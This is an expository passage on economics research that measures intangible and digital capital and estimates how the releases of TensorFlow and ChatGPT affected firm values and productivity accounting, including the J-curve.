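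Using share prices to measure digital capital raises further problems. At a seminar on the research, described in Luohan Academy's *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms*, Neil Thompson of MIT asked why a share price should reflect the value of digital capital and not just the supply of and demand for shares. Shang-Jin Wei of Columbia Business School asked how changes in market structure affect the measurement. Wei's question matters because Hall's method assumes competitive markets, and that assumption is most doubtful for the very large firms that seem to own most of the digital capital. If firms with many IT staff also face weak competition, the regression will attribute some of their monopoly profits to hidden assets.

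Some evidence suggests that digital capital doesn't only reflect investors' enthusiasm. Tambe and colleagues found that firms with 10 percent more digital capital had about 0.2 percent higher value added (output minus materials) two years later, with other inputs held fixed. But the comparison ends around 2000 because the data on computers become unreliable after that, so it can't confirm that the later growth in digital capital was productive.

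### Subtracting tangible assets from the share price

A simpler calculation gives a much larger figure. Ocean Tomo (2026), a firm that values intellectual property, subtracts the net tangible assets of S&P 500 companies from their market capitalisation and counts the remainder as intangible. By this method, intangible assets rose from 17 percent of market value in 1975 to about 92 percent at the end of 2025.

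The remainder includes a lot besides assets. Suppose the insurer has no debt and its shares are worth $500 million in total. The table shows an invented breakdown that no outsider could observe.

| Part of the share value | Amount |
|---|---|
| Buildings, equipment and other tangible assets | $200 million |
| Clean data, the claims route and training, at the cost of rebuilding them | $100 million |
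| Extra profit because the insurer has few competitors | $90 million |
| Growth that investors expect but that won't happen | $70 million |
| A share price higher than even those expectations justify | $40 million |

Ocean Tomo's method would value the insurer's intangible assets at $300 million, three times what they would cost to rebuild. If the share price fell by a fifth in a week, the figure would drop to $200 million, even though the data and the claims route hadn't changed. If the insurer's main competitor went bankrupt, the figure would rise without the insurer building anything.

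Researchers who want to know which assets complement AI skills have to keep those assets separate from weak competition. A shareholder might reasonably call weak competition an asset because it is worth money, but it doesn't make an engineer more productive.

Ocean Tomo also reports that the intangible share stayed near 90 percent from 2020 to 2025 despite a sharp rise in interest rates, and considers this a puzzle because higher rates should reduce the value of distant profits. Part of the explanation is that when the share is this high, even large changes in share prices have little effect on it. If tangible assets are 8 percent of market value, share prices could fall by half and the intangible share would still be 84 percent.

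### Counting the people who build the assets

Firms need skilled people to build digital capital, so researchers can use the number of those people as an indirect measure of it. They count the workers who have online profiles and correct for those who don't. If 40 people on LinkedIn name an insurer as their employer and list machine learning as a skill, and about 80 percent of such workers have a profile, the insurer probably employs about 50 people with that skill.

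Profiles also list earlier jobs, so researchers can reconstruct a firm's staff from before LinkedIn existed. Tambe and colleagues did this with data from early 2018, leaving out the most recent year because people are slow to update their profiles. In 2005, the firms in their long-running group had about 3,200 IT workers on average, or roughly 5 percent of their workforce, compared with about 2 percent nationally.

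Staff counts have advantages over lists of equipment. Tambe and colleagues cite an estimate that measurement error could make up 30 to 40 percent of the variation in the older data on computers. Staff are also a better guide to what a firm is building when it builds a new system on old servers, or rents computing power and owns almost no machines. But counts from profiles leave out contractors, and estimates put outsourcing at 10 to 15 percent of IT budgets. If the firms that outsource most are also the most valuable, the regression will understate how much market value is associated with IT.

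Rock's study of TensorFlow relies on counts drawn from more than 180 million job records and 52 million skill records from LinkedIn. Inferring hidden assets from the hiring of engineers is often reasonable, since firms have little reason to pay for engineers they can't use.

However, a count of engineers can miss the insurer's complementary assets. In its first year the insurer had six engineers and unusable data. A few years later it may still have six engineers, but also clean records and a new claims route. Adding market values to the analysis may help, because investors can sometimes distinguish the later firm from the earlier one, but it also reintroduces the problems with share prices.

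Job adverts show changes in demand earlier than profiles do. According to figures that Rock cites, adverts related to machine learning grew from 0.1 to 0.5 percent of all adverts between 2013 and 2020, and those related to AI from 0.03 to 0.3 percent. But an advert shows only that a firm wants to hire, so a firm that has to advertise a post three times may seem to be investing more than one that fills it at once. Some of the growth may also come from employers renaming work that statisticians already did.

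### Asking firms how they work

A survey can show how a firm organises its work, which neither a share price nor a staff count shows directly. The model study is *Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor* by Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1999, published in a journal in 2002). They linked firms' use of computers to survey answers about work organisation and to several measures of workers' skill.

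Researchers usually turn answers like these into a score. Suppose managers rate their firm from 1 to 5 on several questions, such as how much teams manage themselves and whether line workers decide how to do a job. The insurer averages 4.2, the average for all firms is 3.0, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely firms differ, is 0.8. The insurer's score is (4.2 − 3.0) / 0.8, or 1.5 standard deviations above average.

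To test whether computers and this way of working are complements, a researcher can then estimate

output = a + b × (computers) + c × (organisation score) + d × (computers × organisation score) + other inputs + error.

If d is positive, computers are associated with a larger gain in output at firms with a higher organisation score. Suppose firms that are one standard deviation above average only in computers produce 2 percent more than the average firm, firms that far above average only in organisation produce 1 percent more, and firms that far above average in both produce 6 percent more. The separate gains add up to 3 percent, so the other 3 percent comes from the combination.

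Bresnahan and colleagues looked for complements both in what firms used together and in what the firms produced. Computer use was associated with broader jobs for line workers, more decentralised decisions and more self-managing teams. Both computer use and this form of organisation were associated with more skilled workers. Computers also had a larger effect on the demand for labour at firms that combined them with these practices. Managers believed that computers had increased the skill and autonomy their workers needed. Productivity was a lesser concern of the study, as *Organizational Redesign Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity* points out, so its evidence is mainly about which workers firms want.

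These patterns fit the theory of complements, but good management could also produce them. Unusually capable managers might buy computers, set up teams, hire skilled people and run a productive firm, even if none of these practices made the others more valuable. To rule this out, a researcher would need something that changed one practice without changing the others.

The answers also depend on who fills in the form. One manager may be describing 10,000 people, and a team that head office calls self-managing may need permission for even small purchases. The scores can't be converted into dollars either. A firm that scores 1.5 is ahead of one that scores 0.5, but the scores don't show what it spent to get there or what a buyer would pay for the difference. Factory surveys use a similar scoring method for targets, monitoring and incentives. Tambe and colleagues instead use market values to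 estimate the total amount of digital capital, but they can't identify the practices in it.

### Reading company filings

Every American public company files an annual report, the 10-K, in which managers describe the business and explain its costs. *Intangible Intensity* (Eisfeldt, Hartman-Glaser and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) uses these descriptions to measure intangible investment at nearly all public firms from 2002 to 2023.

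According to Alpha Architect, a large language model first picks out the relevant passages. The researchers then look for patterns among about 10,000 common phrases using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for phrases with similar meanings. A firm's score is the proportion of its text that concerns intangible investment. As a simplified example, if 60 of the 400 phrases in the relevant passages of the insurer's filing are about such investment, the insurer's score is 15 percent.

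The score has three components: knowledge (such as research and technical expertise), customers (such as brands and marketing) and organisation (such as internal processes and management systems). If 20 of the insurer's 60 phrases concern knowledge, 30 concern customers and 10 concern organisation, the components are 5, 7.5 and 2.5 percent. The organisation component is the closest to the organisational capital that AI skills require, and it is the only one that has no substitute in the accounts.

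Firms with high overall scores are younger and smaller and spend heavily on research and staff. Their average Tobin's q is 3.15, compared with 1.34 for firms with low scores. Accounting rules explain some of the difference, because a firm that expenses most of its investment has few recorded assets to divide by. Alpha Architect notes that the gap is smaller once researchers add intangible assets to the accounts.

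Firms that score high on organisation, by contrast, tend to be large companies with a lot of physical capital and modest valuations, such as Walmart and Home Depot. Valuation here means Tobin's q, which compares market value with recorded assets. Walmart can be worth a great deal and still have a low q because it owns so many shops and warehouses. Tambe and colleagues found digital capital concentrated in the most valuable firms, but they ranked firms by total market value, so the two findings are compatible.

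The text also contains information that the accounts don't, since the overall score predicts a firm's later profitability even after the researchers allow for its overheads relative to sales. But managers choose what to write about. A firm may leave out an excellent process so that competitors don't copy it, or write at length about a reorganisation that achieved nothing. The score is also a proportion, so it can fall when a firm opens new warehouses and writes more about them, even if it spends as much as before on its processes.

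Researchers often combine methods, as Tambe and colleagues did with staff counts and market values. The table shows what they can observe with each method and what they may miss.

| Method | What researchers observe | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up past spending | Research costs and an assumed share of overheads | Whether the money bought anything useful, and how quickly the result lost its value |
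| Inferring assets from market value | Share prices, debts and recorded assets | How much of the extra value is market power, optimism or mispricing |
| Counting staff | Skills in online profiles and job adverts | Contractors, and whether the staff have usable data and suitable processes |
| Asking firms about their practices | Managers' answers about how work is organised | What the practices cost and are worth, and how much they vary within a firm |
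| Reading company filings | The proportion of text about intangible investment | Amounts in dollars, and whatever managers leave out or exaggerate |

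## Share prices: the releases of TensorFlow and ChatGPT

A firm with many AI specialists and a high share price may just be a well-run firm that can afford them. To test whether the skills themselves matter, researchers look for an unexpected event that changes the value of AI skills or tools everywhere at once, then check which firms' shares rise. If complementary assets matter, firms that already own them should gain more than firms that would have to build them first. Economists have used the free releases of Google's TensorFlow in November 2015 and OpenAI's ChatGPT in November 2022 as such events.

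### What Google gave away

TensorFlow grew out of a system that Google's AI researchers started in 2011 for the company's own use. Free deep-learning packages such as Theano, Caffe and Torch already existed, but TensorFlow was simpler and more stable, and it ran on anything from a phone to a large group of servers. From 9 November 2015, anyone who knew the programming language Python could download TensorFlow and start training models. According to Rock, people had broadly expected Google to keep such software to itself.

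Google said in a blog post, quoted in Snyder's (2015) *Why Google Is Giving Away Its Artificial Intelligence Secrets*, that it wanted researchers, engineers and hobbyists to exchange ideas faster through working code. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the company was trying to attract developers and recruits. Rock adds a financial motive. If more people can build AI models, Google and every other employer can expect to pay them less.

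It matters more to the study that the release was a surprise than why it happened. In Rock's model, when a skill gets easier to learn, firms that already own assets that complement it become more valuable as soon as investors expect pay for that skill to fall. He therefore tested whether firms with AI staff gained more market value after the release than firms without them.

He measured AI staff by the skills that employees of publicly traded firms listed on LinkedIn in each quarter from 2014 through 2017. LinkedIn sorts about 35,000 skills into clusters, and a firm's score is the running total of its employees' entries in the AI cluster. He left out Google. He also left out firms without data for all 16 quarters, so that new listings and bankruptcies couldn't change the mix. People forget to list skills and sometimes exaggerate them, so he treats the scores as a way to compare firms, not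 as exact counts. When TensorFlow came out, fewer than half of the firms had any AI skills.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

Rock used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. Suppose an insurer with AI staff rises in market value from $10 billion to $13 billion in the two years after the release, while one without rises from $6 billion to $7 billion. The first gains $3 billion and the second $1 billion, so the estimated effect is $2 billion. The first insurer's initial $4 billion lead doesn't affect the result.

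With many firms and many quarters, the calculation becomes a regression. In simplified form:

market value = a × assets + b × education of staff + c × AI skills + d × (AI skills × after the release) + other skills + firm effects + quarter effects + error

Market value here includes a firm's debts as well as its shares. The firm effects remove lasting differences between firms, and the quarter effects remove anything that changes every firm's value by the same number of dollars. The equation also includes other skills, such as cloud computing and data science, so that the AI score doesn't just reflect technical staff in general. The coefficient d is the extra value associated with AI skills after the release, compared with before.

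For d to measure the effect of AI skills becoming easier to get, four conditions must hold. The skills must have become easier to get at the time of the release. Without the release, the market values of firms with and without AI skills would have to have moved in parallel. A firm's market value must not have determined its exposure, as it would have if Google had given rich firms early access. Finally, one firm's exposure must not have changed another firm's value.

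Competition makes the last of these doubtful. If an insurer with AI staff gains $1 billion by taking customers from an insurer without them, which loses $1 billion, the estimated effect is $2 billion even though shareholders as a whole are no richer.

### How much market value rose

The table gives Rock's main estimates. A standard error measures how uncertain an estimate is. If the method's assumptions hold, the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

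| Firms compared | Estimated gain after the release | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All firms, lowest estimate | $7.2 million for each 1% more AI skills | $2.7 million |
| All firms, highest estimate | $11.2 million for each 1% more AI skills | $4.4 million |
| Without the top fifth for AI skills, lowest estimate | $3.1 million for each 1% more AI skills | $1.6 million |
| Without the top fifth for AI skills, highest estimate | $3.3 million for each 1% more AI skills | $1.7 million |
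| 605 firms with any AI skills, against a matched comparison | $1.6 billion per firm | $0.75 billion |
| 60 firms with deep-learning skills, against a matched comparison | $14.3 billion per firm | $4.9 billion |

The estimates for all firms vary with what else Rock held fixed. The lowest comes from also holding fixed each firm's market value in the previous quarter, which should remove some of the effect of momentum or general excitement about AI shares. Without the top fifth of firms, the estimates fall by more than half and are significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning that if the release had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this strong up to one time in ten.

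Rock estimated the gain separately for each quarter and found that it began around the end of 2015, with no clear trend before that. This supports the assumption of parallel movement, though he acknowledges that firms with AI complements tended to do better than others even before the release.

He also worried that firms without AI skills were a poor comparison group, since a restaurant chain, for example, doesn't show what would have happened to a software company. So he used a newer method, synthetic difference-in-differences, which weights the firms without AI skills so that, as a group, they tracked the AI firms as closely as possible before the release. It also gives more weight to the earlier quarters that best predict the later ones. For this comparison, he classified firms only by whether they had any AI skills when TensorFlow came out, and the estimated gains were larger than before.

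### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates differ partly because they use different units. The first four are for 1 percent more AI skills, and the last two are for having such skills at all. Rock gives $720 million to $1.1 billion for a 100 percent increase, which is the effect of a 1 percent increase multiplied by 100. But his equation uses the logarithm of the skill count, so 1 percent increases compound, and about 70 of them double a firm's skills. The estimates for all firms therefore imply about $500 million to $780 million for a doubling.

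The estimates show how much more value firms with more AI skills gained once the news was out. They do not imply that a firm could have earned $500 million by doubling its AI staff.

Firm size matters even more. A 4 percent rise adds $16 billion to the value of a company worth $400 billion, but only $160 million to one worth $4 billion. Rock measured gains in dollars, and AI skills were most common at some of the largest firms, so a few very large firms strongly influence the average. That explains why the estimates shrink when he drops the top fifth, and why the figure for the 60 deep-learning firms is so high.

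LinkedIn counts deep learning as an AI skill, so those 60 firms are among the 605. A gain of $1.6 billion at each of the 605 firms totals about $970 billion, and a gain of $14.3 billion at each of the 60 totals about $860 billion. On these figures, the 60 firms received nearly nine-tenths of the gain, and the other 545 gained an average of about $200 million each. This is only a rough guide because the two estimates come from different comparisons, but Rock also concludes that the gains went mostly to a small group. Firms in the middle of the range for AI skills also gained, but only briefly.

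Nearly a trillion dollars is a lot to attribute to TensorFlow, which is free software, and some of it may come from measuring gains in dollars while the whole stock market was rising, as it did in 2016 and 2017. If every share rises by 20 percent, a $400 billion company gains $80 billion and a $4 billion company gains $0.8 billion. The quarter effects subtract the same amount from both, so most of the larger company's gain remains and may look like a return on its AI skills. Controlling for assets reduces this problem, and so does matching if the market values of some firms without AI skills had been changing by similar dollar amounts. Rock also ran a version that sorted firms into fifths and used the logarithm of market value, which captures percentage changes. He describes the results by fifths as qualitatively similar to the main ones, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than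 its size.

### Tests of why the value rose

Cheaper specialists were only one possible reason for the gain. Rock also used two methods to look for signs that the firms, or the specialists themselves, had become more productive.

He first checked whether firms with more AI skills got more revenue, or more value added, from the same assets and staff. None of the estimates for AI skills was distinguishable from zero, whether he compared each firm with itself over time or with others in its industry. The value-added figures were rough and missing for many firms. The test covers output only through 2017, so it would miss any later improvement that investors already expected.

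The second test partly fills that gap, because an expected rise in a whole firm's productivity should also raise the value of its other skills. Rock repeated the quarterly analysis with placebo skills, which TensorFlow didn't make easier to learn: data science, management, advertising, linear regression and A/B testing (comparing two versions of a product on different customers). The value of deep learning skills jumped when TensorFlow came out, but the value of the placebo skills did not. Linear regression and A/B testing rose slightly, which he counts as weak evidence that specialists became more productive. He also concedes that the jump for deep learning could be noise, because few people listed the skill before the release and the early estimates are very imprecise.

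Rock then tested whether the asset that had gained value was instead a workforce whose tasks machine learning could improve or take over. The reasoning was that a firm with many such tasks has more to reorganise. He used an existing score, based on about 20 questions, that rates occupations from 1 to 5 for their suitability for machine learning, and averaged it across each firm's occupations, weighted by their share of wages. For example, an insurer that spends 60 percent of its wages on adjusters with a score of 4 and the rest on inspectors with a score of 2 has a score of 3.2.

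Firms with higher scores, meaning more work that AI might do, didn't gain value after the release. Almost all the estimates were slightly negative, though none was statistically significant, and in the quarterly analysis these firms seemed to be losing value towards the end of 2017. Rock suggests that they faced pressure to change how they worked, which is expensive, especially for a firm without the staff to do it.

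### What else could explain the gain

Rock inferred the complements from the presence of AI staff and did not observe them directly. Like any staff count, this measure can include engineers who have no usable data. His results fit a rise in the value of clean data and good processes, but they would look much the same if investors had come to value the AI teams more highly.

He also reached the cheaper-skills explanation by elimination, and calls it "a diagnosis of exclusion". He lacked the pay data to test it directly. The productivity and placebo tests make the alternatives less likely but do not rule them out.

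Timing is another weakness. The data are quarterly, so anything else that happened in the last three months of 2015 could have had the same effect. According to Snyder's article, Facebook and Microsoft were also giving away AI software around that time. Rock accepts that TensorFlow may not have been the only cause. For his argument, it is enough that AI skills suddenly became easier to acquire in that period. As signs that they did, he cites sharp rises in programmers' activity on the software site GitHub, Google searches for deep learning, and additions of deep-learning skills on LinkedIn.

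But excitement about AI would produce the same signs. If deep learning became fashionable in late 2015, more people would search for it and add it to their profiles, and investors would pay more for companies known for it, even if nobody expected specialists to become cheaper. Controlling for past market value removes some of this effect, but a fashion that began in the same quarter would still affect the estimates.

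Investors also had to know which firms had AI skills. By 2020 hedge funds could easily buy detailed data on companies' staff, but such data were less common in 2015. Rock therefore sorted firms into fifths, or into those with and without AI skills, so that investors would have needed only a rough idea of who used AI. It is plausible that they knew this much about a large technology company, but less plausible for an insurer with six engineers.

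### How ChatGPT exposure was scored

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had a million users within five days. Anyone could try it without learning to program. Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, studied how the release affected companies whose employees did work that ChatGPT could speed up. They started from O*NET, a US government database that breaks 923 occupations into 19,265 tasks.

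GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model that OpenAI also used in ChatGPT, scored the tasks according to written rules. A task scored 1 if ChatGPT could at least halve the time it took without lowering quality, 0.5 if that would require extra software built on top of ChatGPT, and 0 otherwise. For example, adjusting a telemarketer's sales script scored 1, and connecting heating equipment scored 0. Overall, 14 percent of tasks scored 1 and 22 percent scored 0.5. Because the rules described the model's abilities, the scoring didn't require it to have that information already. On a sample of tasks, its scores agreed closely with those of human research assistants.

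An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks, and a firm's exposure is the average across its employees. If 70 percent of an insurer's employees are adjusters with an exposure of 0.4, and the rest are vehicle inspectors with an exposure of 0.1, the insurer's exposure is 0.31. Eisfeldt and colleagues used online profiles to identify the occupations at 2,518 listed firms, and calculated an average exposure of 0.35. Among the largest companies, IBM ranked near the top, and Starbucks, Walmart and UPS ranked near the bottom.

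### The two weeks after the release

Eisfeldt and colleagues sorted the firms into five groups by exposure and compared the returns of the highest and lowest groups on the day of the release and the ten trading days after it. Adjusted for overall market movements, the most exposed group earned 0.44 percent a day more than the least exposed, or almost 5 percent over the period. The difference was 0.35 percent a day when they also adjusted for features such as a firm's size, profitability and investment. Both daily differences are roughly four times their standard errors.

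The gap opened only after ChatGPT's release and didn't close. It widened again in early March 2023, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4. In the study's first version, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) put the total gap at over 9 percent by the end of that month. Part of it came from the least exposed firms. When the researchers sorted firms within industries, these firms fell relative to the market in the first two weeks after ChatGPT's release. The effect also varied by industry. Financial firms did badly overall, but the more exposed among them did better than the rest. In real estate, the more exposed firms did worse.

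A window of eleven trading days excludes much more unrelated news than Rock's quarters do, but not all of it. On the day ChatGPT came out, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell said that interest-rate rises might slow as soon as December, and technology shares jumped. That news could have favoured exposed firms, which tend to have few physical assets and a high Tobin's q. But Eisfeldt and colleagues got similar results when they controlled for those features, compared firms only with others in their industry, or left out the technology sector.

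The researchers also had to separate firms that could use AI in their work from firms that could sell it. The chip-maker Nvidia, for example, gained because demand for its products grew. They used four measures of whether a firm's products stood to benefit, including the share of its employees with AI skills. Three of the four also predicted higher returns, but controlling for all four only slightly reduced the effect of workforce exposure.

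### Who gained from the savings

Firms can profit from ChatGPT by using it to help employees or to replace them. To distinguish the two, Eisfeldt and colleagues separated each occupation's core tasks from its supplemental ones. If AI does the core tasks, the employer may no longer need the person, but if it does only the supplemental tasks, the person has more time for the core ones. A proofreader's exposure to AI comes mostly from core tasks, and a financial manager's more from supplemental ones.

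After the release, each additional standard deviation of exposure went with a fall of 8 percent in an occupation's job adverts and 0.6 percent in its hourly wages, relative to less exposed occupations. The fall in adverts was about two-thirds larger, and the fall in wages about twice as large, where all the exposure came from core tasks. Share price returns were also 75 percent larger for exposure from core tasks than for exposure in general. Exposed firms became more profitable.

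Dessaint (2025), in the slides *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"*, points out that analysts raised their forecasts of exposed firms' earnings but not of their sales. Analysts therefore expected the firms to produce the same things at lower cost, which resembles the case in Rock's model where shareholders gain because labour gets cheaper. Eisfeldt and colleagues likewise conclude that firms' owners did better out of the release than workers.

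It is less certain that ChatGPT caused the fall in hiring. The job adverts run only to August 2023, when few firms had used generative AI for long and higher interest rates were already hurting recruitment for many office jobs. The pattern also appears between occupations within the same firm, so a general hiring freeze is a less likely explanation. But a firm that had hired too many programmers during the pandemic would show the same pattern.

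### Firms with more data gained more

The same study tests for complements more directly than Rock could, because the researchers measured one likely complement, data. They used two measures of how much data each firm had and found that exposure raised market value significantly more at firms with more data, as one would expect if data and generative AI are complements.

Eisfeldt and colleagues think this also explains why investors didn't expect competition to wipe out the gains. Every firm could start using ChatGPT on the same day, but an insurer owns its claims history, and a new rival would need years to collect its own.

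Good management could explain both the data assets and the higher returns, a problem shared by the survey evidence on computers and work organisation. The measures of data assets may also include people as well as records. *Research Spotlight 2* (Schubert, 2026), a Federal Reserve conference talk that summarised the work, described data assets as either large proprietary datasets or employees' ability to work with data. The second is close to what Rock counted. The first version of the study also found that exposed firms had more organisational capital than others, so part of the return on exposure may be a return on that capital.

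Investors were also guessing, since no firm could have redesigned its work around ChatGPT in two weeks. Schubert compared their guesses with what firms did later, using job adverts that mention generative AI. One was for a product specialist at a property fund, who would use the company's own chatbot, JLL GPT. By the end of 2024, adverts mentioning generative AI were more common at exposed firms. Among equally exposed firms, they were more common at those that already had many staff with technology skills, a larger share of managers and more jobs requiring advanced degrees and experience.

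Schubert also found that when companies told investors what they were paying for in generative AI, they most often mentioned outside vendors and consultants, computing equipment, their own AI models and data preparation. These results fit the prediction that prepared firms would benefit more, though they don't show that the firms earned anything from AI.

### Why exposed firms gained in 2022 but not in 2015

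Rock found no gain for firms whose employees did work suited to machine learning, while Eisfeldt and colleagues found a clear gain for firms whose employees did work suited to ChatGPT. The most likely reason is that firms needed much more to use TensorFlow than to use ChatGPT. In 2015, an insurer with a thousand adjusters needed engineers, clean records and months of development before TensorFlow could help any of them. Without these, its exposure mainly meant that it might have to pay for an expensive reorganisation. In December 2022, an adjuster could open ChatGPT and draft a letter to a customer the same afternoon. Investors could therefore expect some savings even at firms without the complements, and larger savings at firms with good data.

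The two scores also measure different abilities. TensorFlow is mainly useful for prediction, such as estimating which claims are fraudulent, whereas ChatGPT reads and writes text. A letter-writing job could score low for TensorFlow and high for ChatGPT. Rock weighted occupations by pay, while Eisfeldt and colleagues weighted them by number of employees, so a few highly paid specialists count for more in Rock's score.

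His test was also less likely to detect a small effect. He followed quarterly market values in dollars for two years after TensorFlow's release. Over two years, mergers, lawsuits and changes in demand move a firm's value by far more than 5 percent. A gain as large as the one after ChatGPT could have occurred in late 2015 without showing up clearly in his data.

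## Growth accounting: why productivity can look low first and high later

Rock found that firms with AI skills gained market value after TensorFlow's release but didn't measurably produce more from the same staff and equipment. Investors may have overvalued those firms, or the productivity figures may have been too low because they left out the intangible assets the firms were building. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) works out how large this error can be for a whole economy and when it reverses.

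Suppose an economy produces 100 a year. For five years, a tenth of its workers stop making goods and redesign work processes instead, so recorded output falls to 90. The redesign is worth the 10 a year of lost goods, so true output is still 100. After five years, those workers return to making goods, and the new processes add 5 a year to output.

| | Recorded output | Hidden investment | True output | Recorded productivity | True productivity |
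|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Years 1 to 5 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| From year 6 | 105 | 0 | 105 | 105 | 100 |

Statisticians would report productivity falling 10 percent and then rising 17 percent, although the economy's efficiency never changed. It invested 50 in total and now earns 5 a year, a 10 percent return. If it had built trucks instead, statisticians would have counted them as output for the first five years and as an input afterwards, and recorded productivity would have stayed at 100. On a graph, the dip and later rise look a little like the letter J.

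### Missing output and missing inputs

The standard growth-accounting equation is

g(A) = g(Y) − s(K) × g(K) − s(L) × g(L).

Each g is a growth rate. Y is recorded output, K is recorded capital and L is labour. The shares of income that go to capital and labour are s(K) and s(L). The remainder, g(A), is the official growth of total factor productivity.

Now let H be a year's hidden investment and U the stock of hidden capital in use. H belongs in output and U belongs among the inputs. If r is the yearly return on hidden capital and Δ means the change over a year, leaving both out causes an error of roughly

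official growth − true growth = (r × ΔU − ΔH) / Y.

The missing output matters most early on. In the first year of the example, H rises from 0 to 10 and no new process is in use yet, so official growth is too low by 10/100, or 10 percentage points. H stays at 10 from the second year to the fifth, so official growth is correctly zero, but the measured level of productivity is still too low.

In the sixth year, H falls back to 0 and the hidden capital of 50 starts earning 10 percent, or 5. Official growth is (5 + 10)/90, or 17 percent, which is too high. Of the 15 in added output, 5 comes from the new processes and 10 comes from workers returning to jobs whose output statisticians count.

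A real economy never stops building such assets, so the error depends on how fast it builds them. In slides also called *The Productivity J-Curve*, Syverson (2022) gives a simpler formula for this case:

true growth = (1 − η) × g(A) + η × (g(H) − g(K)).

Here η is hidden investment's share of total output. The formula assumes that hidden capital grows at the same rate as recorded capital, and that all income not paid to workers goes to either hidden or recorded capital.

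Suppose η is 5 percent, recorded capital grows by 3 percent a year, and official productivity grows by 1 percent. If hidden investment grows by 20 percent a year, true productivity growth is 1.8 percent. If hidden investment stops growing, true growth is 0.8 percent and the official figure is slightly too high. Even a lot of hidden investment barely distorts the growth figures if it grows at the same rate as recorded capital, since true growth is then 0.95 percent.

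### Estimating the hidden investment

Nobody can observe η directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated hidden investment from market-value regressions. Among publicly traded American firms, each dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about one dollar of market value, and each dollar of accumulated research spending with about two or three dollars. They treated the excess, one or two dollars per dollar of research spending, as unrecorded investment.

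They had no similar company data for software or computer hardware, so they used the highest estimate from the 2002 study of computers by Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang. That estimate was about $12 of market value per dollar of computer capital, with a standard error of $4. They rounded it down to $10, which implies $9 of hidden investment for each recorded dollar. If an insurer buys a claims system for $3 million, the method adds $27 million of hidden investment to national output, even if that insurer never retrained anyone.

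With these adjustments, American total factor productivity was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. These gaps are errors in the level of productivity that built up over decades. In a 2018 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had estimated the 2017 gap at 22 percent, so its size depends a good deal on the details of the calculation.

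Most of the gap comes from software. According to Syverson's slides, software accounted for 12.4 percent in 2016 and hardware for 3.7 percent. Research accounted for almost nothing, because American firms have invested in it at a steady rate for decades. Hardware investment had slowed enough for the error to begin reversing, which made recent productivity growth look slightly too high.

In 2017, AI investment was still too small to have much effect on measured growth. American economic growth had slowed from 2.72 percent a year in 2000–2007 to 2.17 percent in 2010–2017, a difference worth $107 billion in 2017. In the 2018 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked how much hidden AI investment would explain that slowdown. Companies' recorded investment in AI was then about $26 billion to $39 billion a year, so each recorded dollar would have needed between $2.70 and $4.10 of hidden investment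 to account for the difference.

That ratio is modest compared with the one for computers. But $107 billion of hidden investment could explain only one year's shortfall, because hidden investment lowers measured growth only while it is rising. To lower measured growth for seven years, it would have had to rise by about $107 billion every year, and recorded AI spending before 2017 was far too small to support such increases. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also doubted that AI could explain much of the gap in those earlier years. Syverson made a similar calculation for Australia in 2022. If each dollar of the country's $1.9 billion of AI investment came with $5 of hidden investment, GDP was about 0.4 percent higher than recorded.

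### Monopoly profits, bubbles and excuses

The weakest part of the method is its reliance on share prices, which may reflect monopoly profits or a bubble. The estimates of digital capital have the same problem.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the software gap is still notable with a multiplier well below $10. However, the error is roughly proportional to the hidden part of the multiplier, so the 12.4 percent for software would fall to about 5.5 percent at $5 and about 1.4 percent at $2.

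The problem is worse for AI in 2026 because investors' expectations that AI will raise profits have helped push up share prices. A researcher who used those prices to estimate hidden investment, and then raised the productivity estimate to account for it, would be treating investors' expectations as evidence that those expectations are correct.

Critics can also object that the J-curve excuses any disappointing figure, since low productivity can be read as a sign that firms are investing and high productivity as a sign that the investment has paid off. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues have rejected this explanation at least once. Hidden investment looked like a possible reason for the sharp slowdown in American productivity growth after 2004. As Syverson explains, a measurement error could account for the slowdown only if it had changed around 2004 so that the figures understated growth by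 more than before. Hidden investment added more to growth before 2004 than afterwards, so correcting for it makes the slowdown larger.

A harder objection to answer is that the theory doesn't predict when the upturn will come, because nothing in the equations limits how long the early phase lasts. For software, the early phase began in the 1990s, and in 2022 Syverson still wasn't sure that it had ended. For hardware, the reversal began after the dot-com crash, stopped when investment recovered, and resumed with the 2008 recession.

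According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Brynjolfsson bet that American productivity growth would average 1.8 percent over the 2020s. In July 2026, the Harvard economist Jason Furman put the average since the end of 2019 at 2.1 percent, so Brynjolfsson was ahead. But the bet doesn't test the J-curve very well, because he could win even if AI had little to do with the growth.

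A better test would compare industries after the growth of AI spending slows. If the J-curve is right, recorded productivity over the following years should rise faster in the industries that spent the most than in similar industries that spent little. Staff in the high-spending industries will return to work that counts as output, and the new processes will start to generate revenue. If productivity doesn't rise faster, firms either never built the hidden assets or built ones worth much less than investors thought.

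It would also count against the theory if heavy spenders had no early loss of productivity, but there is some evidence of one. Research on American factories, presented at the American Economic Association's session *AI and Productivity* (2026), found that AI lowered productivity at first.

### Counting the AI investment of the 2020s

*AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) applies growth accounting with intangible assets to AI. It divides the economy into an upstream part, which creates software and other knowledge, and a downstream part, which uses them. AI can raise productivity in two ways. The production effect is productivity growth in making software, multiplied by software's share of the economy. The use effect is the growth in software per hour worked, multiplied by the share of income that software earns.

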